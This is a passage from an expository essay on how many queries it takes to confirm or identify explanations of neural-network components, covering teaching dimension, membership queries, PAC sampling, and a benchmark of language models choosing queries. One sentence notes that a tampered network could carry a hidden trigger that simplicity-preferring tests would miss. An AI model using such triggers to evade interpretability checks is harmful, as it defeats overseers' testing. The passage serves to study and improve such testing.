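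Confirming any such neuron with *n* inputs takes at least *n* + 1 queries. *Specifying a positive threshold function via extremal points* (Lozin, Razgon and colleagues, 2018) traces this result to Hu in 1965. The neuron has *n* weights and a threshold, or *n* + 1 numbers in all. If someone has made only *n* queries, there is always a way to change these numbers together that leaves the total minus the threshold the same on every input already tried, but not on some untried input. A large enough change in one direction makes the neuron fire on that untried input, and a large enough change in the other makes it silent. Both versions fit all *n* answers, so *n* queries are not enough to confirm the neuron.

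Anthony, Brightwell and Shawe-Taylor proved in 1995 that this minimum is enough for any neuron that computes a nested function, which adds features one at a time, joining each to the rest with a single AND or OR. An example with five features is "1 AND (2 OR (3 AND (4 OR 5)))". The following six queries distinguish it from the other 94,571 threshold functions of five features.

| Component fires with only these on | Component is silent with only these on |
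|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 1, 4 and 5 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 2, 3, 4 and 5 |

All six inputs are on the borderline. Turning off any active feature in a left-column input stops the neuron from firing, and turning on any inactive feature in a right-column input makes it fire.

Anthony and colleagues conjectured that only nested functions can be confirmed with this few queries. Lozin and colleagues disproved the conjecture with functions such as "1 and 2, or 1 and 3, or 2, 3 and 4", which has four features and takes five queries. In *On Boolean threshold functions with minimum specification number* (Lozin, Zamaraev and colleagues, 2022), they later described all the functions of up to five features that need the fewest queries, but left open which functions of six or more features do.

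The threshold neuron that takes the most queries to confirm is one that never fires. For any input, there is a rival neuron that fires on that input and no other. The rival gives a weight of +1 to each feature that is on in that input and −1 to each feature that is off. Its total on that input equals the number of features that are on. Any other input loses a +1 or gains a −1, so its total is at least 1 lower, and a threshold half a point below the highest total excludes it. Only a query on the chosen input can rule out its rival, so confirming that a neuron with *n* features never fires takes all 2<sup>*n*</sup> queries. With 50 features, that is about 1.1 quadrillion queries, or 36 years at a million queries a second, although someone who can read the weights can confirm it with one sum.

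Confirming that a neuron ignores certain inputs also takes many queries. For plain conjunctions, a single query with the other seven features off showed that "2, 5 and 7" didn't require any of them. A threshold neuron, however, could have small weights on those seven features that affect its output in only one combination. Suppose features 2, 5 and 7 have a weight of 10 each, the other seven have a weight of −1 each, and the threshold is 23.5. This neuron behaves exactly like "2, 5 and 7" except when all ten features are on, when the total is 23 and it does not fire.

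Other weights give threshold functions that disagree with the rule at only one input, which can be any of the 128 on which 2, 5 and 7 are all on or any of the 384 on which exactly two of them are. The test must therefore include all 512 of these inputs, and no others are needed. Confirming the same rule takes only four queries when the alternatives are conjunctions. In general, when the alternatives are threshold functions, each feature the rule ignores doubles the number of queries.

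### Short formulas and typical formulas

Limiting the length of formulas, as Mu and Andreas did, keeps the class smaller, but it doesn't always keep the tests short.

Suppose a component fires when both features in at least one of five pairs are on (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on up to 9 and 10). Learning theorists call an OR of ANDs like this a DNF formula, and they call each AND a term. If the class allows at most five terms and no NOT, Goldman and Kearns's method needs 15 queries. Five queries switch on one pair each, and the component fires every time. The other ten switch on one feature each, and it never fires. Each pair must therefore be a term, and the five pairs account for all five terms the class allows.

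If the class allows a sixth term, the test needs at least 32 queries, by an argument in *DNF are Teachable in the Average Case* (Lee, Servedio and Wan). There are 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, ways to switch off one feature from each pair and leave the other five on, and the component does not fire on any of these inputs. For each input, the class contains a rival rule with a sixth term that requires exactly the five features left on, so the rival fires there and the true rule does not. Switching on any other feature would complete a pair and make both rules fire. The two rules therefore differ only on that input, and each rival needs its own query to rule it out.

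With *n* features in pairs, the same argument gives 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> queries for a formula that mentions each feature once. Servedio (2001) proved in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* that short formulas made of AND and OR have an exponential teaching dimension, which answered a question Goldman and Kearns had left open. A formula is short here if its length grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features.

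These are worst cases, and the average is much lower. Lee and colleagues showed that for DNF formulas with at most *s* terms, the average number of queries grows no faster than *n* times *s*, whether or not the formulas may use NOT. For formulas without NOT that have 1,000 features and at most six terms, their bounds give an average of at most 6,030 queries, while the hardest formula takes at least 320 billion. For rules of any form that depend on at most *k* features, the average doesn't grow with the total number of features, while the worst case grows with its logarithm. Anthony and colleagues had earlier shown that the average for threshold functions grows no faster than *n*<sup>2</sup>.

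However, these averages may not apply to trained components. Each average counts every function in the class equally, and nearly all functions with at most six terms have exactly six. Those take few queries to confirm because the class doesn't allow another term, as with the five pairs when the limit was five. The functions that take many queries are the ones with fewer terms than the limit, including "never fires". If training tends to produce components that are simple compared with the class a researcher has in mind, the average over the class will be far below the number of queries needed to confirm them.

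### Choosing the shortest test

Even when a short test is known to exist, someone still has to find it. Goldman and Kearns showed that finding the shortest test is equivalent to the set cover problem, which is to pick the fewest sets from a collection of overlapping sets so that together they contain every object. Here the objects are the rival explanations, and each input has a set containing the rivals that querying it would rule out.

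Set cover is NP-hard, so a fast exact method for it would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Finding the shortest test is still NP-hard even if no input makes more than three of the explanations fire.

The greedy method is a good way to approximate the shortest test. It picks the input that excludes the most rivals, then the input that excludes the most of those remaining, until none are left. Chvátal proved that the resulting test is longer than the shortest one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of rivals. For "2, 5 and 7" among the plain conjunctions, the greedy method finds a shortest possible test. It first picks the input with only 2, 5 and 7 on, which excludes 1,016 rivals, more than any other input. It then picks the three near misses, which exclude four, two and one more.

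The greedy method is fast relative to the size of a table that lists every explanation's answer on every input, but writing out that table is impractical for the 12 billion formulas that join up to three of Mu and Andreas's visual concepts. Researchers usually have a compact description of the class instead, such as "all conjunctions". Sometimes the structure of the class leads directly to a short test, as it did for conjunctions, but a compact description doesn't always help. Servedio proved that if a component fires only when two threshold neurons would both fire, even calculating the length of the shortest test is NP-hard.

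### Agreeing on an order of preference

All of these tests have to exclude every rival, however odd. They could be shorter if everyone agreed beforehand which explanation to accept when several fit. *Preference-based Teaching* (Gao, Ries and colleagues, 2017) studies a teacher and student who share an order of preference over the class. The student picks the most preferred explanation that fits the answers, so a test for an explanation doesn't have to exclude the rivals ranked below it.

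In the single-exception class, if the plain rule ranks above all its variants, confirming the plain rule takes no queries and confirming a variant takes one, at its exception. The hardest member of the class therefore needs one query instead of 1,024. In the larger class that also contains the other conjunctions, ranking plain rules above rules with exceptions brings the number of queries for "2, 5 and 7" back down to four.

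In *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (2011), Zilles, Lange and colleagues had already found a way to derive an order from the class itself. Their method, recursive teaching, removes the explanations with the smallest teaching sets, recomputes the teaching sets for those that remain, and repeats until the class is empty. An explanation removed later doesn't have to be distinguished from those removed earlier, so in effect it ranks above them. The recursive teaching dimension is the size of the largest teaching set used in this process. Gao and colleagues proved that, for finite classes, no order of preference can achieve a lower number.

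Zilles and colleagues applied this to conjunctions that may require features to be on or off. Two queries are enough for any of them, however many features there are. For "2, 5 and 7", the first query switches on only those three features and the second switches on all ten. The component fires both times, so no consistent rule can include any of the other seven features, because each was off once and on once. The eight rules that still fit require some, all or none of features 2, 5 and 7 to be on. The student chooses the one that requires all three, because the order ranks longer rules higher.

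This is the opposite of preferring the simplest explanation, which most people would try first. The plain conjunctions show how much the direction of the order matters.

| Agreed order | Shortest test for "2, 5 and 7" | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 5 and 7 on (fires), then the three near misses (silent) | 1 |
| Fewest features first | all on except 2, all on except 5, all on except 7 (silent each time) | 128 |
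| Most features first | 2, 5 and 7 on (fires) | 8 |

Preferring the simplest rule saves only one query out of four, because the rivals "5 and 7", "2 and 7" and "2 and 5" are all simpler than the true rule and still take three separate queries to exclude. It saves none for the rule that requires all ten features. This preference shortens tests a great deal when the rivals that are hard to exclude are more complicated than the true explanation, as rules with exceptions are, and very little when they are simpler.

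It is still unclear how short tests can become with the best possible order. In the single-exception class, the recursive teaching dimension is 1, the same as the VC dimension. *Matching-based Parameters in Machine Teaching* (Simon and Telle, 2026) describes it as a big open problem whether the recursive teaching dimension is always at most a constant times the VC dimension. The best known bound grows with the square of the VC dimension. *A Note on Hardness of Computing Recursive Teaching Dimension* (Manurangsi, 2023) shows that, under a standard assumption about hard problems, no method can compute the recursive teaching dimension of a given class substantially faster than brute force.

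### When the order is wrong

A conclusion reached with fewer queries is only as reliable as the preference order used to reach it. If the component requires feature 9 as well as 2, 5 and 7, a researcher who prefers the fewest features makes the three queries in the table, sees the component stay silent each time as expected, and wrongly accepts "2, 5 and 7". If the component requires only 2 and 5, a researcher who prefers the most features makes one query, sees the component fire as expected, and wrongly accepts the same explanation. Nothing in the answers gives either researcher a reason to suspect a mistake, but the four-query test would have exposed both mistakes.

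A student can rely on the order because the teacher knows the right answer. Zilles and colleagues give an example with four features, in which the teacher presents two firing inputs, 0100 and 0111. Most people would guess that the rule requires the first feature to be off and the second to be on, because a helpful teacher would have varied those two if they didn't matter. A researcher testing a component has no such teacher. If features 2, 5 and 7 are on in every input the researcher tried, that reflects what the researcher expected and isn't evidence about what the component requires.

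Theorists of teaching worry about a related problem called coding tricks. A teacher and student could number all the inputs and explanations, and agree that each input stands for the explanation with the same number. One example would then be enough to convey any explanation, and the example's answer wouldn't matter. As a safeguard, Goldman and Mathias proposed requiring that additional correct examples never change the student's conclusion. Preference-based teaching and recursive teaching both meet this requirement.

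The check rules out secret codes, but it doesn't require the preferred explanations to be more likely to be true. Gao and colleagues define the preference-based teaching dimension using whichever order makes the tests shortest. With a suitable order, six examples are enough to teach any threshold rule on real-valued inputs, regardless of the number of inputs. This result assumes that the teacher and learner share an order, so someone studying a neuron could rely on it only if they had a separate reason to think that neurons follow that order.

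Indirect support from similar components, which Laudan and Leplin's argument allows for, might be such a reason to prefer simplicity. With that support, it would be reasonable to rely on the four-query test. It would be much less reasonable for a network that someone may have tampered with, because a researcher who prefers simple rules would accept the explanation without trying the input that sets off a hidden trigger.

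## Finding an unknown explanation: membership queries

A researcher studying a new component usually has no explanation to confirm, so they choose inputs, watch the outputs and try to work out which explanation in the class is right. Learning theorists call this exact learning with membership queries. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) illustrates it with poker. Someone who doesn't know the rules can lay out two hands and find out whether the first beats the second, as often as they like. They then get one guess at the rule, which must be exactly right.

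OPT(*C*) is the number of queries the best strategy needs in the worst case, when the explanation is the one in class *C* that takes it the most queries to find.

A strategy can be adaptive, choosing each input based on the answers so far, or it can use a fixed list of inputs, which allows all the queries to run at once. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017) also covers intermediate strategies with a few rounds of simultaneous queries.

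Choosing each query in light of earlier answers can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. Suppose a component reads one measurement with 1,023 levels and fires whenever the level is at or above some cutoff. Counting the rule that never fires, there are 1,024 possible rules. An adaptive researcher can test the middle level, then repeatedly test the middle of the remaining range, and identify the rule after ten queries. A list of queries fixed in advance must include all 1,023 levels, because two neighbouring cutoffs give different answers at only one level.

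### Two lower limits

A counting argument gives the first lower limit on the number of queries. On any input, some of the remaining explanations predict that the component fires and the rest predict that it doesn't. In the worst case, the answer matches the majority, so at least half of the explanations remain. Getting from |*C*| explanations down to one therefore takes at least log<sub>2</sub>|*C*| queries. If an answer can take *r* different values instead of two, the same argument gives log<sub>2</sub>|*C*| divided by log<sub>2</sub> *r*. Choosing inputs at random barely helps, since Bshouty reports that even a randomised strategy that is right only three times in four needs at least log<sub>2</sub>|*C*| − 1 queries.

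The second limit is the teaching dimension. When any successful strategy stops on a component that computes *f*, the inputs it tried have ruled out every explanation except *f*, so they form a teaching set for *f*. The number of queries is therefore at least the size of the smallest teaching set for *f*. Applying this to the explanation that is hardest to confirm gives OPT(*C*) ≥ TD(*C*).

### Ten queries for ten features

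Ten queries are enough to identify any of the 1,024 plain conjunctions of ten features. Each query leaves one feature off and switches on the other nine. The component fails to fire if and only if it requires the missing feature. For example, a component that requires features 2, 5 and 7 doesn't fire on the three inputs that leave one of them off, but fires on the other seven. No strategy can guarantee success with fewer queries, since log<sub>2</sub> 1,024 is 10. The inputs don't depend on earlier answers, so for this class a fixed list is as good as an adaptive search.

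Someone who already suspected the same rule could have confirmed it with four queries. The best of those four for confirming the rule, with only features 2, 5 and 7 on, is a poor choice for someone who doesn't know it. Only eight of the 1,024 rules predict that the component fires on that input, so if it doesn't fire, 1,016 rules remain. In general, 2<sup>*k*</sup> of the rules predict firing on an input with *k* features on. With nine features on, that is 512 rules, exactly half.

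If the rule requires only a few features out of many, an adaptive search needs far fewer queries than there are features. Bshouty traces the idea of testing in groups to Robert Dorfman, who wrote in 1943 about screening American conscripts for syphilis. Testing every man separately was expensive, but one test on a mixture of blood samples could clear a whole group. Similarly, one query can switch off a group of features, and if the component still fires, it requires none of them.

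Suppose a rule requires at most three of the 1,105 visual concepts that Mu and Andreas used, and a researcher could switch each concept on or off. The researcher starts with all of them on and switches off the first half of the list. If the component stops firing, the first required concept is in that half; otherwise it is in the other half, if the rule requires any concept at all. Repeated halving locates this concept in 11 queries. Two more searches of the same kind find the others, so 33 queries are always enough. There are about 225 million such rules and each query has only two possible outcomes, so no strategy can guarantee success with fewer than 28 queries.

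### Components that fire on one input

Another class contains the functions that fire on exactly one input. With ten features there are 1,024 of them, as many as there are plain conjunctions. A component that responds only to one password would be an example.

One query is enough to confirm any of these functions, because each fires on an input where all the others are silent, but finding an unknown one can take 1,023 queries. Angluin proves this by imagining an opponent who doesn't pick a function in advance and replies "silent" to every query as long as at least two functions remain. Each reply rules out only the function that fires on that input, and every remaining function is consistent with all the replies. Lecture notes from the University of Washington call this class a needle in a haystack and contrast it with classes in which a searcher can keep halving the possibilities.

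*From Exact Learning to Computing Boolean Functions and Back Again* (Goschin, 2012) describes teaching as the best case of this kind of search, in which the searcher happens to guess the best queries every time. For one-input functions, guessing this well reduces the number of queries needed by 1,022.

### The extended teaching dimension

For the one-input functions, counting gives a lower limit of 10 and the teaching dimension gives 1, both far below 1,023. Hegedüs (1995), in *Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning*, and Mikhail Moshkov studied a measure, now called the extended teaching dimension, that accounts for the difference. It also applies the idea of a teaching set to functions outside the class.

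Let *h* be any function of the inputs, whether or not it is in the class. A specifying set for *h* is a set of inputs such that at most one explanation in the class agrees with *h* on all of them. The extended teaching dimension, ETD(*C*), is the smallest number *k* such that every *h* has a specifying set of at most *k* inputs. If *h* is in the class, its specifying sets are its teaching sets, so ETD(*C*) is at least TD(*C*).

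For the one-input functions, the hardest *h* is the function that never fires. Each input rules out only one member of the class, so it takes 1,023 inputs to leave at most one. A researcher can get these same answers, with the component not firing on any input they try, and can't stop while two explanations still fit. The same reasoning works for any *h*, so OPT(*C*) ≥ ETD(*C*).

Bshouty states the limits on both sides, which hold whenever ETD(*C*) is at least 2:

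max(ETD(*C*), log<sub>2</sub>|*C*|) ≤ OPT(*C*) ≤ ETD(*C*) · log<sub>2</sub>|*C*| / log<sub>2</sub> ETD(*C*) + ETD(*C*).

The right-hand side is at most 2 · ETD(*C*) · log<sub>2</sub>|*C*| / log<sub>2</sub> ETD(*C*). The three classes below each have 1,024 explanations, but finding the right one is much harder in some classes than in others.

| Class | TD | ETD | Best adaptive search | Shortest fixed list | Upper limit from the formula |
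|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain conjunctions of ten features | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Cutoffs on 1,023 levels | 2 | 2 | 10 | 1,023 | 22 |
| One-input functions of ten features | 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 2,046 |

The upper limit comes from a strategy called halving. For each input, the function *h* gives the output predicted by the majority of the surviving explanations. The researcher queries a specifying set for *h*. If all the answers match *h*, at most one explanation is left and the search is over. If an answer differs from *h*, it rules out every explanation that agreed with *h* on that input, which is at least half of the survivors. This can happen at most log<sub>2</sub>|*C*| times, so the search takes at most about ETD(*C*) · log<sub>2</sub>|*C*| queries.

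The division by log<sub>2</sub> ETD(*C*) comes from refining the strategy. The researcher first looks for a single query that is sure to remove a reasonable share of the survivors, and uses a specifying set only when a large majority of the survivors agree on every input. An answer against the majority then removes nearly all of the survivors. Moshkov constructed classes that need this many queries, up to a constant factor.

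In Angluin's version of the majority vote, the searcher proposes *h* and someone replies with an input on which it fails. Nobody can give that reply for a neuron, so the searcher has to use the specifying set instead. Balcázar, Castro and Guijarro (2001), in *A General Dimension for Exact Learning*, later found a single measure that approximates the number of queries needed for any type of query.

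### Checking the class itself

All of these searches assume that the class contains the right explanation, and confirming that assumption takes many more queries than the search. Goschin compares two tests for a function *f*. One distinguishes *f* from the rest of its class, and the other proves that *f* belongs to the class. Passing both would identify *f* among all functions, so the two tests combined must include every possible input. Four queries confirm "2, 5 and 7" among the plain conjunctions, so proving that the component is a plain conjunction takes at least 1,020 of the 1,024 inputs.

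Proving that a component is not a plain conjunction takes few queries, if someone knows which to make. A specifying set plus at most one more input excludes the whole class, which takes at most 11 queries for ten features. Suppose a component fires when features 2, 5 and 7 are on, except when 9 is the only other feature on. Two queries are enough to rule out a plain conjunction, because the component fires with only 2, 5 and 7 on but does not fire when 9 is also on. The ten-query search never tries either input. It gets the same answers as it would for the plain conjunction "2, 5 and 7", so the researcher would accept that explanation.

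### Few relevant features, decision trees and neurons

Suppose a researcher knows only that a component depends on at most *k* of its *n* features, in any way at all. Bshouty reports that finding the function takes at least on the order of 2<sup>*k*</sup> log *n* queries and at most on the order of *k* · 2<sup>*k*</sup> log *n*. A simple method by Peter Damaschke achieves the upper figure:

1. Query a list of inputs in which any *k* features take every combination of on and off somewhere in the list.
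2. Find two inputs on the list that gave different answers. Change one into the other, half of the remaining differences at a time, until a single feature accounts for the change in the answer. The component depends on that feature.
3. Look for two more inputs that gave different answers but agree on all the features found so far, and repeat the search between them. If there are no such inputs, the search for features is over.
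4. Read off the function from the first list, which already contains every combination of the features found.

For three relevant features out of 1,105, a probability argument shows that a list of 160 inputs exists for the first step. The three searches in the second step take at most 11 queries each, so 193 queries are enough in total. There are about 49 billion functions of this kind, so telling them apart takes at least 36 queries. Doubling the number of features to 2,210 would add about 19 queries to the method's total.

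Extra relevant features require far more queries. The component may fire for only one of the 2<sup>*k*</sup> settings of its *k* relevant features, so in the worst case a searcher has to try them all. With 20 relevant features, that is more than a million queries, even if the searcher knows which 20 they are.

A decision tree can involve many features and still take fewer queries to identify than an arbitrary function of those features. It checks one feature, uses the result to choose which feature to check next, and gives its answer after at most *d* checks. A tree of depth five can involve 31 different features, although it checks at most five of them for any one input. Treating it as an arbitrary function of 31 features would require more than two billion queries.

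*Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon, 2019) gives a fast randomised method that takes about 2<sup>2*d*</sup> + 2<sup>*d*</sup> log *n* queries, ignoring constants and some smaller factors. When *n* is very large, the second term dominates and matches the known lower limit. The paper also reduces the number of queries needed by fast methods that use no randomness, from about 2<sup>18*d*</sup> log *n* to about 2<sup>5.83*d*</sup> + 2<sup>2*d*</sup> log *n*. At depth five, 2<sup>5.83*d*</sup> is about 600 million, compared with 1,024 for 2<sup>2*d*</sup>.

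The number of queries needed to identify a threshold neuron depends heavily on the signs its weights can have. Bshouty reports that if every weight is 0 or 1, the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of features. If weights can also be −1, the class contains, for each input, a neuron that fires only on that input. These are the rivals to the neuron that never fires, so finding the right neuron among ten-feature candidates can take at least 1,023 queries. Trained neurons have weights of both signs, so only some other restriction on the class could guarantee a short search.

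### Which input to try next

The most useful rule of thumb during a search is to query the input that splits the remaining explanations most evenly. This greedy strategy uses the fewest possible queries for all three classes in the table above.

Bshouty and Makhoul (2018), in *On Polynomial Time Constructions of Minimum Height Decision Tree*, also give a short proof that the greedy strategy never takes more than ln|*C*| times as many queries as the best plan. If only a tiny minority of the surviving explanations disagreed with the rest on every input, each query might remove only that minority, and even the best plan would be long. So if the best plan takes OPT(*C*) queries, there is always an input whose minority makes up at least 1/OPT(*C*) of the explanations still to be removed. The greedy strategy picks an input at least as good as that one, so each query removes at least that fraction,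 and the reductions compound. For a class of 1,024 explanations, the guarantee is a factor of about 6.9.

A greedy choice can be a mistake, because an even split now may leave two groups that are hard to split later. The best plan has to look ahead through all possible answers:

OPT(*C*) = 1 + min<sub>*x*</sub> max(OPT(*C*<sub>*x*,fires</sub>), OPT(*C*<sub>*x*,silent</sub>)),

where *C*<sub>*x*,fires</sub> contains the explanations that predict firing on input *x*, *C*<sub>*x*,silent</sub> contains the rest, and OPT is 0 for a class with one member. Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest showed that finding the best plan is NP-hard. Later results imply that no fast method can guarantee a factor noticeably better than ln|*C*| either, unless every NP problem has a fast solution. In that sense, nobody is likely to find a fast general method with a much better guarantee than the greedy one.

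"Fast" again means fast relative to the size of a full table of explanations and inputs, and nobody could write out that table for 12 billion visual formulas. Angluin noted that the majority vote faces the same obstacle in most practical settings. The researcher could instead take the vote over a sample of the remaining explanations, but would then need a way to sample them fairly.

Allowing for wrong answers increases the number of queries needed. Bshouty recounts a puzzle by the mathematician Stanisław Ulam about guessing a number between one and a million with yes-or-no questions, when the person answering may lie once or twice. If one of *q* answers may be wrong, each explanation can produce *q* + 1 different sequences of answers, one with no error and one for each place the error could fall. The number of possible sequences, 2<sup>*q*</sup>, must therefore be at least *q* + 1 times the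 size of the class. For the 1,024 conjunctions, this raises the minimum from 10 queries to 14.

### Images that divide rival models

Vision scientists have used the same principle to compare neural networks as models of human sight. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) observed in *Controversial stimuli* that networks trained on the same images agree about almost all new images of the same kind, so those images are nearly useless for deciding which network better matches human sight. They instead made images on which two networks confidently disagreed, and showed them to people. Whatever a person answers, at least one of the two networks must have given a different answer.

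To make an image that network A sees as a 7 and network B sees as a 3, they began with random noise and adjusted the pixels step by step to increase the score

min{*p*<sub>A</sub>(7), 1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>(3), *p*<sub>B</sub>(3), 1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>(7)},

where *p*<sub>A</sub>(7) is the probability that network A gives to the image containing a 7. The score is high only if both networks are confident and they disagree. The researchers required at least 0.75, which they couldn't reach for every pair of networks and digits. The adjustments used the slopes of the two networks' outputs, but the people whose vision was under study only had to look at the finished images.

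The first experiment compared nine networks that recognise handwritten digits. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial images (20 for each of the 36 pairs of networks) and 100 ordinary test images. The second experiment compared seven networks that recognise objects in small photographs, using 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary ones. The researchers ran this second experiment twice, each time with 30 new people and a new set of controversial images.

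Over the whole set of images, the network that best predicted people's ratings was Analysis by Synthesis, which models what each digit looks like. On the ordinary digits alone, networks trained only to label images predicted the ratings better. In the second experiment, the best network overall was a hybrid that models images as well as labeling them, but another network predicted better on the ordinary photographs. A researcher who tested only ordinary images would have picked a different network in both experiments.

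No network predicted people's answers as well as other people's answers did. Strictly speaking, then, every explanation was ruled out, and the experiments ranked false ones. Many of the images made so that two label-learning networks would disagree didn't look like any digit to people, which counts against both networks.

Golan and colleagues would have preferred to choose images by how much each was expected to reduce uncertainty over all the networks at once, but found this too difficult for networks this complex. *An Information-Theoretic Framework For Optimizing Experimental Design To Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes* (2026) takes a similar approach to the narrower question of whether neurons early in a sensory system encode only sensory evidence or combine it with prior expectations. So far its predictions have been tested in simulations.

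Rival descriptions of a neuron could be compared in the same way. An English phrase has no gradient to follow, but a language model could write passages that fit one description and not the other. Random text seldom contains such near misses.

### Language models as experimenters

AI agents that run such experiments, as some did for Tigges and colleagues, need to choose good queries. In *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a benchmark of 96 hidden functions, including ciphers, physical systems and logic circuits. A language model makes a set number of queries, then predicts the function's output on new inputs. The researchers tested 19 models in July and August 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

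In the circuit task, the hidden function is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates. The model sets each input wire to 0 or 1 and receives the output of every gate, so a circuit with eight gates returns eight bits per query. For four input wires and eight gates, Yin and colleagues put the number of possible circuits at about 10<sup>12</sup>, or roughly 40 bits, which would require at least five queries. Their formula gives about 4.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> circuits, which raises the minimum to six. Both minimums are lower limits based only on counting circuits, and the number of queries needed can be far higher, as the one-input functions show. The paper also describes the teaching dimension as an upper limit on the number of queries, but it is a lower limit.

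With ten queries, OpenAI's o3 correctly predicted the outputs for 64% of new inputs on the easy circuits and 24% on the hard ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62% and 37%. With 30 queries and two attempts at each prediction, Gemini's scores rose to 88% and 58%. The query limit may explain some of the failures on hard circuits, since Yin and colleagues estimate that a ten-wire adding circuit takes 11 to 14 queries, but ten should have been enough for the easy circuits.

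Wasted queries are easier to see with the ciphers. If a cipher replaces each letter with a fixed substitute, one query containing the whole alphabet reveals every substitution. Leading models often used all their queries on single letters or short words. University students solved all the easy ciphers with ten queries, while the best model's accuracy was 64%. On circuits, the students did better than the best model only on the hard ones, scoring 67% against 47% on a sample of three. On three easy circuits, they scored 67% and the best model scored 70%.

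Yin and colleagues also withheld all answers from three models until the last query, so the models had to work from a fixed list of queries. On circuits and ciphers, the models did about as well as when they saw each answer right after its query. Yin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models couldn't adapt their strategy. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because for some classes, such as the plain conjunctions, adapting can't improve on a good fixed list.

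Given ten queries on an easy circuit with eight wires, o4-mini tried all the wires off, then each wire on by itself, and only one input with two wires on. It got none of the test inputs right. A component that requires features 2, 5 and 7 would stay inactive on all ten of these inputs, whereas switching off one feature at a time and leaving the others on would identify the rule.

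## Settling for approximately right: random samples and neuron descriptions

People who describe neurons rarely need to rule out every explanation but one. A description that is right for 99% of the text a model reads would be useful, and for some classes of explanations, finding one takes far fewer tests. Leslie Valiant proposed this weaker goal in 1984, and learning theorists call it probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

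To claim that an explanation is right for 99% of inputs, the researcher has to state a distribution, which is a source that supplies each possible input with some fixed probability, such as random passages from one text collection. The error of an explanation is the probability that it gives the wrong output for an input from that source. The researcher chooses the largest acceptable error, ε, and the largest acceptable probability, δ, that an unrepresentative sample leads to an explanation with more error than ε.

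### How many random inputs are enough

Suppose an explanation has an error above ε. Each random input has a chance of more than ε of exposing it, so the explanation survives *m* independent inputs with a probability below (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>, which is less than e<sup>−ε*m*</sup>. There are at most |*C*| such explanations in the class, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |*C*|e<sup>−ε*m*</sup>. Setting this equal to δ gives

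*m* = (ln|*C*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

After *m* random inputs, the researcher can accept any explanation in the surviving set with at most a δ chance that its error exceeds ε. For the 1,024 plain conjunctions, 1% error and 95% confidence, *m* is (6.93 + 3.00)/0.01, or about 993. Doubling the size of the class adds 69 inputs.

| Explanation class | Number of explanations | Random inputs for 1% error and 95% confidence |
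|---|---|---|
| Plain conjunctions of ten features | 1,024 | 993 |
| Formulas with up to three of Mu and Andreas's visual concepts | about 12 billion | about 2,600 |
| Threshold neurons with 50 features | at most 2<sup>2500</sup> | about 174,000 |
| All on/off functions of ten features | 2<sup>1024</sup> | about 71,000 |

Random sampling is inefficient for the conjunctions, since ten well-chosen queries identify the rule exactly. The formula has to hold for every distribution, so it often overestimates the number of samples needed. If all 1,024 inputs are equally likely, every other conjunction differs from "2, 5 and 7" on at least 64 of them. About 159 random inputs are then enough to rule out all the others with 95% confidence, which is still about 16 times the number of well-chosen queries needed.

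Confirming that a threshold neuron with 50 features never fires takes 1.1 quadrillion queries if the explanation has to be exactly right, but only 174,000 random inputs if 1% error is acceptable. Accepting some error doesn't remove the need to restrict the class of functions, however. For the class of all functions, the formula gives 71,000 draws from a set of 1,024 inputs, which is far more than querying every input once.

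Someone who already has an explanation needs fewer random inputs. An explanation with an error above 1% would match the component on all 300 random inputs less than 5% of the time. A match on all 300 therefore confirms, with 95% confidence, that the error is at most 1%, provided that the researcher settled on the explanation before drawing the inputs. This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the class, and the true function doesn't have to belong to it. A teaching set doesn't give the same guarantee, because it rules out only the rivals that the researcher thought to include.

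Angluin showed that a searcher can also do without the helper who replies to a wrong proposal with an input on which it fails. The searcher instead tests each proposal on a random sample of inputs and accepts the first proposal that passes. With the same error and confidence, the first proposal needs 369 inputs, and each later one needs 69 more than the one before.

### Exceptions that random inputs miss

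Suppose a component doesn't match its explanation on one input in a million. To have a 95% chance of seeing a mismatch at least once, a researcher needs ln(20) × 1,000,000 random inputs, or about three million. With the 993 inputs from the table, the chance is about 0.1%. In a model that processes a billion inputs a day, the mismatch would occur about a thousand times daily.

Exact confirmation takes so many queries because it must rule out rival explanations that differ from the true one on a single input. Those rivals don't matter here, because an explanation that is wrong on one input in 1,024 already counts as right. But the same tolerance can also let through explanations that miss most of what a component does. A conjunction of eight of the ten features fires on only four inputs, so "never fires" is 99.6% accurate as a description of it, and any other conjunction of eight features is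 more than 99% accurate. Neurons that respond to something specific are inactive on most inputs, so plain accuracy is a weak test of their descriptions.

The guarantee also no longer holds when the inputs come from a different source. If no input is more than *w* times as common in the new source as in the old one, an error of ε can grow to at most *w*ε. If *w* is 50, an explanation that was wrong 1% of the time could be wrong up to half the time. If the new source contains inputs that the old one never supplied, the old error rate no longer limits the new one. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran into this problem with the BERT neuron whose pattern changed between text collections. A larger sample of Quora questions would only have made them more confident that the neuron was about song meanings.

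### When no description fits exactly

Real neurons rarely match any description on every input, so discarding each description at its first mismatch would soon leave none. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) analyse methods that instead pick the best-scoring label from a list of concepts. They assume the list is finite and the test images are drawn independently at random from one source.

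The simplest score is accuracy, the share of images on which the neuron and the concept are both on or both off. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured accuracy of every concept on the list is within

*r* = √( ln(2|*C*|/δ) / (2*m*) )

of its true accuracy, where *m* is the number of images. The label with the best measured score is then at most 2*r* worse than the best label on the list.

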